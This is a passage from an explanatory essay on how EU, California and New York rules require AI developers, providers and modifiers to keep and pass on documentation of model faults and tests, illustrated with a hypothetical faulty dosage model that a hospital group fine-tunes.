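The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. The EU amended it in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current text.

The strictest documentation rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI in some medical devices. The provider (roughly, the company that puts its name on the system) must write technical documentation, including test logs and signed test reports, before selling the system, and must keep the documentation up to date. If the dosage model were part of such a system, the company would have to save the results of run 31 even after it stopped paying for the logging tool.

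Providers must keep this documentation available to national authorities for 10 years. If a provider goes bankrupt or closes, each member state decides how authorities can still get the documentation. The 10 years start when the system goes on the market, so a provider could lawfully delete its test records while hospitals still depend on the system.

The minimum retention period for logs of the system in use is only six months. In August, Anthropic searched stored test transcripts and found one of its cybersecurity incidents, which had happened more than six months earlier, in January 2026. A provider that kept its logs for only the minimum period might have already deleted the ones it needed.

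The provider must give organisations that use the system instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that those organisations can understand. The instructions must also cover known circumstances that may endanger health, which would include the dosage fault. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to the OAIS standard of independent understanding. But the provider doesn't have to check that a newcomer can follow the instructions, and they are meant for the system's users, not for engineers who later take it over from the people who built it.

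Most of this doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that technical standards weren't ready. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and companies may keep selling new copies of them. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

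The amendment also relaxed a duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Companies must now support their staff in learning but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### A duty to pass on known faults

Under the AI Act, a company becomes the legal provider of someone else's system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then help the new one comply.

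The 2026 amendment specifies that this help to new providers includes documentation, access for testing and, where relevant, "informing the new providers about known limitations and failure modes". Because a provider that refuses could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, this is close to a legal duty to hand over hazard notes.

The original provider can also avoid this duty easily, by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One reason for the exception is that the rules can draw in original providers who never worked in a high-risk area, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out. But the exception means that one sentence in a use policy could release a company from telling a hospital about a fault the company already knows about.

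The duty to disclose faults covers finished systems. A company that supplies only a model must instead agree in writing with the high-risk system's provider on what information to supply. This requirement exempts most open-source components but not general-purpose models. It doesn't specify how a developer would make such an agreement with someone who downloaded the weights anonymously.

### General-purpose models

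Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep two sets of documentation. The first includes evaluation results and must be given to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, on request. The second is for companies that build the model into their own systems, and must give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. As a rule of thumb, the EU counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

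The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the contents of the second set: the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, technical specifications, integration instructions, and information about the data. The list doesn't include evaluation results or known hazards. A conscientious developer would add them, because a company can hardly understand a model's limitations without them. But a developer who followed only the list could send evidence of a fault to the regulator and not to the hospital.

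The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, gives developers a standard way to comply. Its Model Documentation Form states who should receive each piece of information. Two fields would be very useful to anyone tracing a hazard, one for the name and version of any general-purpose model that the documented model derives from, and one for proof of the model's identity, such as a hash. Developers also use the form to explain how and why they made their main design choices in training, but only regulators receive that explanation.

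Developers who commit to the documentation form in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to keep every earlier version of their documentation for 10 years after release. A later reader could then see what a warning said before someone edited it, if the developer was willing to share the earlier versions. The Code encourages developers to publish their documentation but doesn't require it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which doesn't contain the form.

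Open-source developers don't have to produce either set of documentation unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Chae and colleagues note that a model card is often enough to meet the information requirement. A developer whose card explains only how to run the model can therefore be exempt from explaining its limitations.

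There is little public evidence yet of how well developers comply. The Commission has been able to fine them only since August 2026, and they have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies. These discussions may well have improved the documentation, but outsiders can't see the results.

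### When does a modifier become a provider?

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model may take on a provider's duties for the new version. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) limit this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

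That is an enormous amount. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the comparison comes down to the amount of text. Suppose the company trained the dosage model on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the hospital group fine-tuned it on 100 million:

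> share of original compute ≈ 100 million / 10 trillion = 0.001%

To reach the one-third threshold, the hospital group would need more than 30,000 times as much clinical text. Merging and quantisation would almost never reach it, because they involve little or no training.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion of a third of the original compute, and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. It wants most developers to be able to adapt models without a heavy regulatory burden. The threshold may be a reasonable guide to whether a model has gained major new abilities, but it is a poor one to whether the old safety documentation is still true. Several of the fine-tuned models that Han and Takahashi tested had much lower safety scores than the official release, and it is very unlikely that any of their makers used that much compute.

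The guidelines also don't specify whether one company's successive modifications count together, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes. It is even less clear what should happen when four different people each make a small change.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. This seems right, since the hospital group can't vouch for training it never saw. But readers also need the original developer's documentation, and if the original model is open-source, the law may not require any.

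The hospital group could still have full documentation duties under the high-risk rules, which depend on what a system is for. If its dosage system counts as a high-risk medical device, using very little compute would not exempt the group.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Each time they release such a model or a substantially modified version, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and publish a framework for managing that risk. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change, so a later reader should be able to find out why a safety rule was removed.

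Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive details from these documents, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require the documents to be understandable to outsiders. Under the law, catastrophic risk means events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, or over a billion dollars in damage. An ordinary dosage fault would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk, even in a model large enough for the law to cover.

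An early dispute over SB 53 was about how to read a published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The two sides disagreed about a current document even though the people who wrote it were available to explain it, so a reader in ten years will have more trouble.

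New York's legislature passed a stronger rule on test records in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Large developers would have had to keep enough detail about their safety tests for third parties to replicate them, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The replication rule resembles a Preservation Objective in OAIS, and the retention period would have prevented records from expiring while the model was still in use. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and probably removed the replication rule. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027.

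### What developers have promised

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of models it uses significantly within the company from then on. It committed to keeping them for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and store the transcripts with the weights.

This promise goes further than the laws above, which are about documents. But it doesn't mention the test questions, system prompts and grading rules that an engineer would need to repeat an old test on those weights, and it doesn't give outsiders access to the weights. Anthropic evidently still has Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users, but outsiders can't easily check whether it still has its other models.

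Developers' main safety documents are system cards, long reports that they publish alongside major models. In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, some were late or missing. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available, and xAI published one for Grok 4 about six weeks after launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and argued that the model wasn't advanced enough to need one.

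Developers also revise these documents. Anthropic has added changelogs to some of its system cards, so a reader can see what it corrected and when. OpenAI often documents a new variant in an addendum to an existing card, as it did for GPT-5-Codex. An addendum avoids repeating the original card, but a reader who finds only the addendum misses most of the evidence. An evaluation record that cites a system card should therefore give the card's date and include a copy.

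### Who falls outside

The people in the dosage example would mostly escape these rules:

| Who | EU rules for general-purpose models | EU rules for high-risk systems | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that made the dosage model | Apply if the model is general-purpose and not exempt as open-source | Apply if it sells a high-risk system | Doesn't apply below 10²⁶ operations |
| The hospital group | Don't apply, because it used too little compute | Will apply if its system is a high-risk medical device | Doesn't apply |
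| The developer in Lisbon | Don't apply, because changing a prompt isn't training | Will apply if the app is a high-risk medical device | Doesn't apply |
| A hobbyist who merges or quantises the model | Don't apply | Don't apply | Doesn't apply |

The EU's rules don't cover the hobbyist, because the modification is too small and because the rules apply only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Chae and colleagues add that SB 53 doesn't apply to most open-weight models, because the few models known or expected to exceed its threshold are closed.

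If a hobbyist quantises a model and leaves out the model card, a developer in Lisbon who uses that version may have a legal duty to document a fault that nobody was required to disclose.

The rules also leave gaps when companies close or change hands. The EU's rule on bankrupt providers covers only high-risk systems. When one company buys another outright, the buyer normally takes on its legal duties. But in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its models, while Inflection continued under new management. After a deal like that, the original company can still be required to document its models even though the people who understand them have left. There is no public evidence that Inflection lost safety information this way, but the ten-year retention rules wouldn't prevent it, since a company can keep a document that nobody there can interpret.

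### Would stricter duties help?

The main argument for stricter duties is that documentation takes its writer's time but mainly benefits strangers. A law can make this work part of somebody's job, and because the law also applies to competitors, no company falls behind them by being careful. Another argument is that, after years of voluntary documentation, most model cards on Hugging Face still have no entry for limitations.

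Opponents of disclosure rules could use research that Chae and colleagues cite on nutrition labels and privacy notices. It found that compulsory disclosure often fails to inform people, crowds out more useful information and puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. That answers the concern that readers won't understand the documents, but even an expert can miss one important warning in 80 pages.

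Paper compliance is also a risk, as in the Nimrod safety case. The AI Act requires technical documentation that will "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies". An author with that aim has a reason to play down faults that a hazard note should make prominent. Regulators can counter this by testing models themselves. A 2026 implementing regulation covers how the Commission gets access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, so officials can compare the documents with the model's behaviour.

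The burden on open development is also a serious objection. A student who has to complete a long form before uploading a merged model will probably either not upload it or upload it anonymously without a model card. Even companies found the EU's high-risk rules harder to prepare for than the EU expected, which is partly why it postponed them.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Anyone who publishes a model could be required to pass on the serious hazards they already know about, including those on the parent model's card, and to state whether they have tested for them. This would take most hobbyists a few minutes, but it would give developers a reason not to look for hazards, since they would only have to disclose the ones they know about. The EU requires adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, and a similar requirement would be needed for smaller models that companies sell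 for dangerous uses.

It may also be better to place part of the duty on the hosting site. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model, not the site that hosts it, as the provider. But Hugging Face already links derivative models to the parent models their makers declare, so it could display the parent's hazard notes on the derivative's page, marked "not tested on this version", until the uploader supplies a test. Most of the work would then fall to one company with engineers instead of a very large number of volunteers. Someone who receives only the file still wouldn't see the notes unless the site also wrote them into the file's metadata.
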